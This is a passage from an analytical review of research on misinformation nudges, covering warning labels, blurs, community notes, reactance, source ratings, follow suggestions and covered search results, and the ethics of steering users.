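Measured uncover rates range from 5% to about 85%, but identifying which row of the table applies also requires a matching figure for unblurred posts.

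### Can a designer predict the direction?

The argument that nobody can read the direction off the design has three premises:

1. The same nudge sets off opposing responses.
2. The strength of each response varies with the person and the post.
3. Viewing, believing, sharing and commenting can move in different directions.

If these are true, a description of the nudge leaves out much of what determines the result.

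*Effects of Warning and Information Labels on Consumption* (Bushman, 1998) compares the theory that a warning makes a product more appealing (the "forbidden fruit" effect) with the rival theory that it makes people avoid the product (the "tainted fruit" effect).

Bushman offered 360 students three cream cheeses. Some students saw a label with the fat content, some saw the same label with a health warning from the US Surgeon General, and the rest saw no label. Students who saw only the fat content wanted the full-fat cheese less than students who saw no label. The label with the warning did not reduce how much students wanted it, but both labels led students to choose lower-fat cheese.

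Students who saw the warning wanted the fatty cheese no more than those who saw no label, and the difference between the warning and information labels fell just short of statistical significance. These results don't support Bushman's conclusion that the warning made people want the cheese more. At most, the warning may have provoked some resistance that cancelled out the effect of the information.

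*Segmentation-Based Blood Blurring*, an eye-tracking study of gory videos, gives more direct evidence that a blur can attract attention. Viewers looked longer at the bloody areas when the researchers had blurred them. The paper attributes this to curiosity, but also suggests that blurring made the scenes easier to bear. Only the curiosity explanation would apply to the salt-water post, since a steaming glass isn't hard to look at.

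### Reactance

Some people may also uncover or share a post out of reactance, the resistance that arises when people feel their freedom to choose is under pressure. Reactance motivates them to restore the freedom they feel they are losing (Rosenberg and Siegel, 2018, *A 50-Year Review of Psychological Reactance Theory*). *When Visual Communication Backfires* counts even attempted persuasion as a threat to that freedom. A user who resents the cover on the salt-water post might uncover it, share it in protest, or decide that the platform is hiding a cure.

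Wording has a modest effect on reactance. *Message effects on psychological reactance*, which pools 33 studies, found that language more threatening to people's freedom increased reactance. The correlation was 0.20, which means wording accounted for about 4% of the variation in reactance between people. "You must not share this" should therefore provoke somewhat more resistance than "Fact-checkers rated this false". It is less certain whether that resistance changes what people do. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier research disagreed about how reactance affects persuasion.

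*Examining the Effectiveness of Social Media Warning Labels* (Zhang, 2024) tested whether a label works differently when it clashes with a person's worldview. In March 2022, 229 American crowdworkers reported their attitudes to immigrants and then saw a mock tweet falsely claiming that immigrants were stealing 20% of American jobs. One group saw a label calling the claim false, another saw a neutral label ("Learn about U.S. immigration and relevant government policy"), and a third saw no label. Zhang wrote the labels and did not credit them to AI. Participants rated the tweet's credibility and said whether they would like or share it.

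On average, neither label clearly changed credibility or intentions, but the effect on credibility depended on people's attitudes. The table shows the changes that Zhang's statistical model implies, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Participant's attitude to immigrants | Change with the "false" label | Change with the neutral label |
|---|---|---|
| Less hostile than average (by one standard deviation) | −0.41 | −0.37 |
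| Average | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| More hostile than average (by one standard deviation) | +0.14 | +0.37 |

The average combines a fall in credibility at one end of the range of attitudes with an apparent rise at the other. Zhang concludes that the "false" label made the tweet more credible to people whose worldview it contradicted. However, the supporting statistic shows only that the label's effect varied with attitude (p = .04). The label might instead have lowered credibility among less hostile participants and had no effect on the others.

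Reactance probably didn't cause the pattern either. People who saw the neutral label weren't told they were wrong, so they should have resisted it less, yet its effect varied with attitude at least as much.

Zhang found that people who resented the labels also found the tweet more credible, with a correlation of 0.71. But hostility to immigrants may lead someone both to believe the tweet and to resent the label. Zhang's analysis of reactance adjusted for age, gender, race, education and income, but not for attitudes to immigrants. To show that reactance itself raises belief, an experiment would have to vary how forceful the label is while keeping its verdict the same.

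### Different people, reasons and outcomes

Other evidence suggests that responses vary from person to person. *Litmus Test of the Forbidden Fruit Effect* (Gosselt et al., 2012) cites research in which high age ratings made films and games more attractive to children aged 8 to 17 but may have put off younger ones. Papakyriakopoulos and Goodman found no overall change in engagement from the labels on Donald Trump's tweets, but an increase among users who were usually more passive. Responses to labels attributed to AI have also differed by political party, though the differences were not the same in every study.

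The reason given on a label can also matter. In *Effects of Automated Misinformation Warning Labels*, Lim and Perrault (2024) showed 200 American crowdworkers false political posts and let them select "like", "comment" and "share". They treated these selections as intentions. They told participants that an automated fact-checker had produced the labels, but they had taken the posts from fact-checking sites and assigned the labels at random.

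| Label on a false post | Would like | Would comment | Would share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 25% | 3.8% |
| "This post may be false" | 8.0% | 20% | 2.5% |
| Users have reported many similar posts as false | 8.0% | 20% | 4.3% |
| Users have reported many of this account's posts as false | 6.2% | 21% | 4.5% |
| The post is spreading widely and very quickly | 8.5% | 21% | 7.5% |

The label about rapid spread drew more sharing than any other label. Rapid spread may be a good reason for a detector to flag a post, but readers may take it as a sign that the post is important news. The effect also depended on politics, since people would share 11% of posts with this label that suited their own party and 4.5% of those that suited the other party.

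The comparison with unlabelled posts is less reliable because participants saw the first two kinds of post in one task and the last three in a later one, and the order could have affected the results. It is safer to compare the three labels in the later task with each other, and among these the label about spread still led clearly. Each label had about 400 responses, so 7.5% is only around 30 shares.

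Lim and Perrault's results offer some support for the third premise, since the plain warning reduced willingness to comment but did not clearly change willingness to like. An earlier mock-feed experiment comes closer to showing opposite effects, because accuracy prompts improved the quality of the news people shared but somewhat increased likes on false posts.

### Most measured effects are reductions

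The results may be less erratic than the argument so far suggests. In the experiments that Martel and Rand pooled, fact-checkers' labels reduced belief in false posts by 12.9% even among the people who most distrusted fact-checkers. The researchers consider fears of backfire "likely overstated", according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024). *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* similarly reports that corrections in survey experiments almost never increase belief in the claim they debunk.

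The best field evidence also shows reductions in engagement. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) tracked 40,078 posts on X for which volunteers had proposed notes between March and June 2023. A note became public on 6,757 of them. They compared each of these posts with a weighted combination of posts whose notes never became public, matched so that views, likes, replies and reposts had followed the same course before the note became public. This removes much of the selection bias in simpler comparisons, although the posts with public notes may have been more clearly false.

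The first column below shows the change over the 48 hours after a note appeared. The second shows that change divided by the change in views, following the two-step model.

| Observed action | Change after the note | Approximate change per view |
|---|---|---|
| Views | −13.5% | Does not apply |
| Replies | −21.9% | −10% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −35% |
| Reposts | −46.1% | −38% |

Likes and reposts fell mostly because people who saw the post were much less willing to endorse it or pass it on. The notes arrived too late to prevent most of the spread, so reposts over a post's whole life fell by only 11.6%.

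Without other information, a designer should therefore expect a clear, correct verdict to reduce sharing of a false post. This means the strong claim, that the direction of the effect can't be predicted, is wrong. The direction is still hard to predict for viewing, for particular groups of users and for vaguer messages. This uncertainty matters most for covers, because hiding a picture can make people curious about it, while labels and notes leave the post visible. Covers have also reduced engagement with false posts, as in the Canadian feed, but far fewer experiments have tested them.

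### Backfire, no clear change or criticism

A flag backfires if it increases belief in the claim or support for it, compared with the same post without a flag. People often call a rise in engagement with a flagged post a backfire, but total engagement alone can't establish that belief or support increased.

| Result | Support for the claim | Total engagement |
|---|---|---|
| True backfire | Rises | May rise |
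| Null result | No clear change | No clear change |
| Critical response | Falls or stays the same | Rises |

Suppose the salt-water post would get 100 approving comments and 50 critical ones without a label, but 70 approving and 120 critical ones with one. Total comments rise from 150 to 190 even though support has fallen.

Twitter's labels in 2020 may have attracted many comments of this kind. In Zannettou's *I Won the Election!* (2021), the typical user received about three times as many retweets on labelled tweets as on others. But in a random sample of 150 tweets that quoted a labelled one, 37 mocked the claim or its author, 19 debunked the claim and only 6 reinforced it. Based on software that inferred each user's politics, Republicans posted 73% of the labelled tweets and Democrats wrote 57% of the tweets quoting them.

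Zannettou had no comparable sample of unlabelled tweets, and Trump's tweets attracted plenty of mockery even without labels, so the labels may not have caused it. The results also depend on the sample. In a separate set of 50 quoting tweets that Twitter had also labelled, 43 reinforced the claim, probably because Twitter was looking for comments that repeated it.

Community Notes offer a better before-and-after comparison. *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts* (Chuai, Lenzini and colleagues, 2024) analysed 2.2 million replies to 1,841 posts on X. After volunteers' notes appeared, anger in the replies rose by 13.2% and moral outrage by 16.0%, with larger increases on political posts. The replies mostly targeted the post or its author, which suggests people were angry about the misinformation rather than the note.

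Replies became angrier but not more numerous. Based on Slaughter's averages, posts received about 186 replies for every 100 reposts in the two days after a note appeared, compared with 128 without the note. A platform that added these actions together would miss the shift from sharing posts to arguing about them.

People can resent a correction and still accept it, so anger at a label doesn't mean the label backfired. In *Encounters with Visual Misinformation and Labels Across Platforms (2020)*, an interview and diary study, many participants found labels paternalistic, biased or punitive, but the sample was too small to show whether labels strengthened anyone's false beliefs.

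A null result may mean that the nudge did nothing, that the study was too small to detect its effect, or that opposing effects cancelled out. Zhang's experiment had only about 76 people in each group, so it could have missed a small average effect. Its results by attitude also suggest that some opposing effects cancelled out. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by using larger samples and deciding in advance which groups to compare.

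### Could a click bring more of the same?

Critical comments can still help a false post spread if the feed's ranking system counts every comment as a sign of interest. Clicking to uncover a blurred post could have a similar effect. Lim and Perrault explain that feeds recommend posts similar to those a user has engaged with. If the ranking system counts that click as engagement, a user who uncovers the salt-water post out of curiosity could start to see more posts about miracle cures.

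Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a feed starts by showing a user ten false, flagged posts a week. For every two the user opens, the ranking system adds one to the next week's ten. The weekly number eventually settles at:

flagged posts per week = 10 / (1 − 0.5 × share opened)

Without blurs, the user reads half the flagged posts, and the number shown settles at about 13.3 a week. With blurs that make the user curious enough to open 80% of them, it settles at about 16.7. If the blurs also carry the persuasive warning from the first table, the user engages with 8% of flagged posts instead of 10%. That comes to about 1.33 engagements a week with or without the blurs, so the feedback exactly cancels the benefit of the warning. With the blurs, the user also reads twice as many false posts, about 13.3 a week instead of 6.7.

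The warning would still have some benefit if the feedback were weaker, but would be counterproductive if it were stronger. The example assumes that the system gives equal weight to stopping to read a post and uncovering it, but a system might give more weight to uncovering because a click is more deliberate. A platform could break the loop by leaving uncovering clicks out of its ranking or by demoting the posts it flags.

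None of the experiments described so far measured this feedback. The mock feeds had no ranking system that learned from uncovering clicks, and Facebook's 5% uncover rate doesn't measure what users saw next. The results of Facebook's sharing panel test may be a sign that the feedback can also work the other way, with less sharing leading to less misinformation in the feed. Slaughter and colleagues counted views from ranked and chronological feeds together, so their results can't show how the notes affected X's ranking.

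A platform could measure the feedback loop directly by blurring the same posts for two random groups of users and counting clicks to uncover a post as a sign of interest for only one group. If the loop exists, that group should see more flagged posts than the other over the following weeks.

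## Steering toward reliable posts, and when steering becomes manipulation

A platform can steer users towards reliable posts by highlighting those posts, rating their sources or suggesting accounts to follow. In one experiment, highlighting changed which news people found credible. Source ratings and account suggestions have had little effect on what most people read or whom they follow. Steering also raises an ethical problem, because a nudge that works equally well on the wrong posts may manipulate users rather than inform them.

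### Colouring the feed

*NudgeCred* (Bhuiyan, Horning and colleagues, 2021) describes a browser extension that changed how news posts looked on Twitter. Posts from 25 mainstream news organisations turned green. If a direct reply contained a question mark, the post turned yellow instead and showed the number of questions. Posts from 397 websites with a record of questionable content faded, which made them harder to read. Users could hover over a post to see why its appearance had changed. The extension relied only on lists of sources and a search for question marks, so no AI judged the posts.

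The first version had no green highlights. People who saw its yellow highlights rated the highlighted posts as slightly more credible than people who saw no highlights did. With nothing marked as reliable, yellow may have looked like a recommendation, so the researchers added green.

They then tested all three colours on 430 Americans in the summer of 2019. Each person rated the credibility of nine tweets in a simulated feed, three of each type. The feed had colours for 199 people and none for the other 231.

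| Type of post | Average credibility, no colours | Average credibility, with colours |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream source, no questions (green) | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Mainstream source, questioned (yellow) | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Unreliable source (faded) | 0.46 | 0.37 |

The gap in ratings between green and faded posts nearly doubled, from 0.16 to 0.30. Bhuiyan and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on people's politics or their trust in the media. But these ratings are self-reported, and they show only that people accepted the extension's classification of the source. A false story from a listed newspaper would have stayed green until somebody questioned it.

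Twelve people also used the extension on their own Twitter feeds for five days. Nine liked it overall, and seven noticed the yellow posts most. Seven distrusted the rule that turned posts yellow. One pointed out that the *New York Times* has many sceptical readers who question its stories, while most of Fox News's followers agree with what it posts. Counting questions would therefore penalise an outlet for having a mixed audience. Another participant tended to assume that posts without colour were valid, which is the same problem missing flags cause.

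### Source ratings in everyday browsing

Rating a post's credibility is different from choosing what to read. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022) reports a field test of NewsGuard, a service whose journalists score news sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria. In search results and social media feeds, its browser extension puts a green shield beside links to sites that score at least 60 and a red shield beside links to lower-scoring sites. The scores measure the credibility of a source, not the accuracy of each article (*Friends as Sensors*, 2026).

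In late May and June 2020, the researchers encouraged a random group of American survey participants to install the extension. Of the 3,337 people who completed both surveys, 968 also shared their browsing records. In the encouraged group, 80% had the extension running both at the start and in the last week.

After three to four weeks, the shields had made no detectable difference to how often people visited reliable or unreliable sites, or to average belief in false claims about COVID-19 or the Black Lives Matter movement. The study was large enough to rule out average effects of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation.

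One reason is that most people had little to improve. More than 65% of those who shared their browsing records had not visited a single unreliable site in the weeks before the test. Among the 10% of people with the worst news diets, the average score of the sites they visited rose by 5.4% while the extension worked. It rose by 8.6% in the two weeks after NewsGuard began charging and the free shields lost their colours.

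Aslett and colleagues suggest that these people gradually learned which sources to avoid. That is possible, but they hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and it covers only about 97 people, some with the extension and some without. The result is a good reason to run a larger study on heavy readers of unreliable news, but it is not yet good evidence that the shields help them.

The contrast with Bhuiyan's experiment isn't surprising. His participants had to judge each post with its colour in front of them, while Aslett's could ignore the shields. Aslett's participants may also have seen few shields, since the median participant spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages, where several would have appeared together.

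### Suggesting accounts to follow

If a user follows a reliable account, its posts can keep appearing in the feed without further nudges. Those posts could also make other measures more effective, since the prompts in the 2024 experiment on X worked better when users also saw uncontroversial true news.

Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust*, tested what happens once people do follow such accounts. They asked 3,395 people in France and Germany to follow two accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks and turn on notifications. Some followed news organisations, and others followed accounts about cooking, cinema or art. Following the news improved people's knowledge of current affairs and the accuracy of their beliefs. Just over half of participants said they would keep following the news accounts, according to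 UC Davis' *Does Following News on Social Media Help People Tell Fact from Fiction?*

Getting people to follow reliable accounts outside a study is the hard part. In February 2025, Kurek, Budak and colleagues bought advertisements on X for their study *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025), aimed at followers of five accounts that had spread health misinformation. They identified these accounts using PolitiFact's verdicts, not AI. The advertisements suggested following either the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, or Those Nerdy Girls, a team of scientists who explain health research. Some simply asked people to follow the account, while others urged them to "break the bubble" and explore something new.

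| Suggested account and message | Times shown | Clicks | Click rate | New followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC, plain | 6,806 | 64 | 0.94% | Unknown |
| CDC, "break the bubble" | 7,305 | 114 | 1.56% | Unknown |
| Those Nerdy Girls, plain | 7,075 | 59 | 0.83% | 2 |
| Those Nerdy Girls, "break the bubble" | 7,396 | 59 | 0.80% | 1 |

Those Nerdy Girls gained three followers, at a cost of about $164 each. The researchers couldn't count the CDC's new followers because the CDC declined to share its list and X no longer gave them affordable access to this data. If clicks on the CDC's advertisements had led to follows at the same rate, it would have gained four or five followers. The advertisements were displayed 28,582 times but may have reached fewer people, because X may have shown an advertisement to the same user more than once.

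A follow-up survey of 400 X users who were sceptical of vaccines or science helps explain the result. They were generally reluctant to act on advertisements. Many also distrusted the CDC, and Those Nerdy Girls put people off because it was unfamiliar. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of advertising failed, but it doesn't show that followers of misinformation would reject a suggestion from a friend.

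A more personal approach did slightly better with a different audience. *Incentivizing News Consumption on Social Media Platforms Using Large Language Models* (Askari, Chhabra and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 28 bots replied to Twitter users who posted about sport, entertainment or lifestyle. GPT-2 wrote a reply to fit each tweet, and the researchers added a link to a news site and a suggestion to follow it. Users already followed about 14 news accounts, and those who received a reply followed about 0.7 more than the control group. They did not share more news, and the effects appeared mainly among people who already posted about politics.

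Incentives can do more. *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* reports that X users given an incentive to unfollow hyperpartisan influencers later engaged with more accurate news. But economists usually define a nudge as something that leaves people's economic incentives largely unchanged, so a platform that paid people to unfollow accounts would not be nudging them.

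### Automatic and reflective nudges

Automatic nudges make an action harder or less visible and can succeed without the user thinking about it, while reflective nudges give the user a reason to think. Many measures do some of both.

| Measure | Automatic part | Reflective part |
|---|---|---|
| Blur with no text | Hides the post and adds a click | None |
| Blur with an explanation | Hides the post and adds a click | Gives a reason to avoid the post |
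| Explanatory overlay beside a visible post | Little or none | Gives a reason to doubt the post |
| Pause prompt | A delay, if the user must respond | Asks the user to think |
| Faded post | Makes the post harder to read | A reason, if the user looks for it |

The blur is near the automatic end of this range, while the overlay and the pause prompt are near the reflective end. A blur with an explanation has both automatic and reflective elements, so if fewer people open the post, those who didn't may have found the explanation convincing or just not bothered to click.

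Bhuiyan and colleagues chose automatic nudges because people scrolling through a crowded feed may lack the time or motivation to assess every story. They acknowledge that such nudges may teach users little and lose their effect over time.

Nudges also differ in transparency, meaning whether users can tell what a nudge is for. The colours in Bhuiyan's extension were automatic but transparent, because users could look up the reason for them. Askari's bots openly encouraged people to follow the news, but they had human names and headshots, so people may not have realised that a machine was nudging them.

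### Hiding the wrong search results

*Nudges to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search on Debated Topics* (Rieger, Draws and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments, led by researchers at Delft University of Technology, that tried to separate the effect of hiding search results from the effect of warning about them. Participants had a clear opinion on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and each saw 12 search results, six on each side. The warnings were about confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that agrees with one's existing views, and did not say that anything was false. The researchers decided where the warnings went, without AI flags, and recorded what people clicked.

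In the first experiment, with 282 people, one group saw ordinary results. A second group saw covers over four of the six results that agreed with the participant's opinion, and a third saw covers over four results chosen at random. Each cover carried a warning, advice to choose another result and a button to reveal the hidden one.

The second experiment, with 307 people, repeated these conditions and added two groups who saw the warnings without covers. One group saw them on results that agreed with their opinion, and the other, which had 53 people, saw them on random results. The table shows the average percentage of people's clicks that went to results agreeing with their opinion. Someone with no preference for either side would score 50%.

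| What people saw | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary results | 58% (80 people) | 53% (63 people) |
| Warnings and covers on agreeing results | 34% (102 people) | 34% (62 people) |
| Warnings and covers on random results | 55% (100 people) | 56% (62 people) |
| Warnings alone on agreeing results | Not tested | 41% (67 people) |

Covering some of the results that agreed with people's views overcorrected their bias. About two thirds of their clicks went to results they disagreed with, partly because only two of the eight results left visible agreed with them.

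Covering random results left this balance almost unchanged, but the covered results still drew fewer clicks. In the second experiment, results with warnings made up a third of the page and received 24% of clicks when visible and 12% when covered (p < .001). Rieger and colleagues conclude that people who saw only a warning avoided the result when the warning was correct, while people who saw a cover avoided the result whether or not the warning was correct.

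This is why the researchers consider covers potentially manipulative. A warning about confirmation bias is a bad reason to avoid an article that contradicts one's opinion, so if people were responding to the reason, the effect should disappear when the warning is on such an article. If the effect persists, it probably comes from hiding the article, and whoever controls the covers could use them to steer people away from anything.

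The argument is sound, but the evidence for it is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The test of whether wrong placement affected covers and plain warnings differently gave p = .02, above the .005 threshold the researchers had set because they were testing ten hypotheses. They also never tested a cover without a warning, so they could only infer the effect of hiding a post on its own.

Of the people who saw covers, 56% never revealed a result. Rieger and colleagues take this as a sign that many ignored the warnings, but the warnings advised people to choose another result, so someone who followed that advice would have behaved the same way. It also isn't foolish to trust a warning one can't check, and people couldn't check whether these warnings were mistaken without removing the cover.

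Plain warnings may be less reliable for misinformation than for confirmation bias. People know their own opinions, so they can easily tell when a visible article disagrees with them, but they often can't tell whether a health claim is true. ChatGPT's wrong verdicts lowered belief in true headlines even though the headlines were visible. Leaving a post visible lets users compare it with the verdict, but they may still be unable to tell whether the verdict is right.

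### Does an optional nudge respect choice?

The case that covers, overlays and prompts respect users' choices runs as follows:

1. The option stays open, because users can still see and share the post.
2. The reason for the nudge is visible.
3. Users could refuse the nudge without much trouble.
4. The decision therefore remains theirs.

*Beyond Harm* (2023) defends reflective nudges on similar grounds, arguing that they encourage people to think without limiting what they decide. This argument is more convincing for overlays than for blurs, and three cases show its weaknesses.

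Suppose an AI mistakes the nurse's post for the salt-water claim she was correcting, and the platform covers it with the words "False health claim". The label gives users a reason to skip the post, and they can easily tap to see it anyway, but those who heed the label will miss good medical advice. An honest mistake like this isn't manipulation, and it doesn't take away anyone's freedom, just as a friend's bad advice doesn't. But the cover also hides the evidence that would expose the mistake, which an overlay would leave in view. This reasoning also leaves out the nurse, who loses part of her audience without being offered any choice and would at least need a way to appeal.

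If a post is blurred without any text, users can't see the reason for the blur, so the second premise is false. Printing a reason may not be enough, since some students in Kaiser's laboratory study mistook the cover for a virus warning. Hartwig and colleagues, in their review of misinformation measures, call a measure transparent only if users can understand why the content may be misleading. By that standard, a reason is visible only if people understand it, which a platform could test by asking them what the blur was for.

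The hardest case is a platform that blurs criticism of itself. A platform might cover posts about its own safety failures with the words "This may be misleading" and let users remove the cover with one tap. If 60% of the people who would have read the posts don't bother, the criticism loses most of its readers, even though everyone can still choose to read it.

All three premises could seem true to each user, because each premise concerns one person looking at one post. The abuse lies in which posts the operator chooses to flag, and users can't see that from their own feeds. The argument therefore needs a fourth premise, that the operator applies the same standard to posts that help it and posts that hurt it. Outsiders would need records of the flags to check this.

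Bhuiyan and colleagues recognise a similar risk in their design. A platform could abuse the list of trusted sources, and users could turn an accurate green post yellow just by replying with a question. They suggest that platforms, users and news producers agree on the criteria, perhaps through a body like Meta's Oversight Board.

### Feeds that already steer, and settings that users control

A common reply to the charge of manipulation is that every feed nudges its users, so designers should make those nudges beneficial. *Trustworthy Misinformation Mitigation with Soft Information Nudging* (2019) takes this view from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whose book *Nudge* popularised the idea. Infinite scrolling, for example, nudges people to consume news passively.

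Every feed steers users by its order and layout, so removing the blurs would not end the steering. This is a good answer to anyone who objects to all steering, but it doesn't show that any particular nudge is acceptable, because an operator that blurs its critics' posts could truthfully say the same.

Letting users control the nudges is a more promising answer. *Helping Users Tackle Algorithmic Threats on Social Media* (2020) proposes that users adjust nudges by hand or through partly automated settings. A user might choose covers only for posts flagged with the highest confidence and overlays for the rest. Someone who dislikes covers could turn them all off at once instead of tapping through each one.

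These settings wouldn't stop an operator from flagging its critics, because it would still choose which posts to score and how. To prevent that, users would need a choice of who supplies the flags, as they have on networks that allow outside moderation services. The default would also matter a lot, because many people never change their settings, and those who most often share false posts might be the first to turn the nudges off.

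People may also accept a nudge without changing what they do. In Aslett's study, 94% of the participants who installed NewsGuard after being encouraged to do so felt neutral or positive about it, but its shields had no measurable average effect on what people read.
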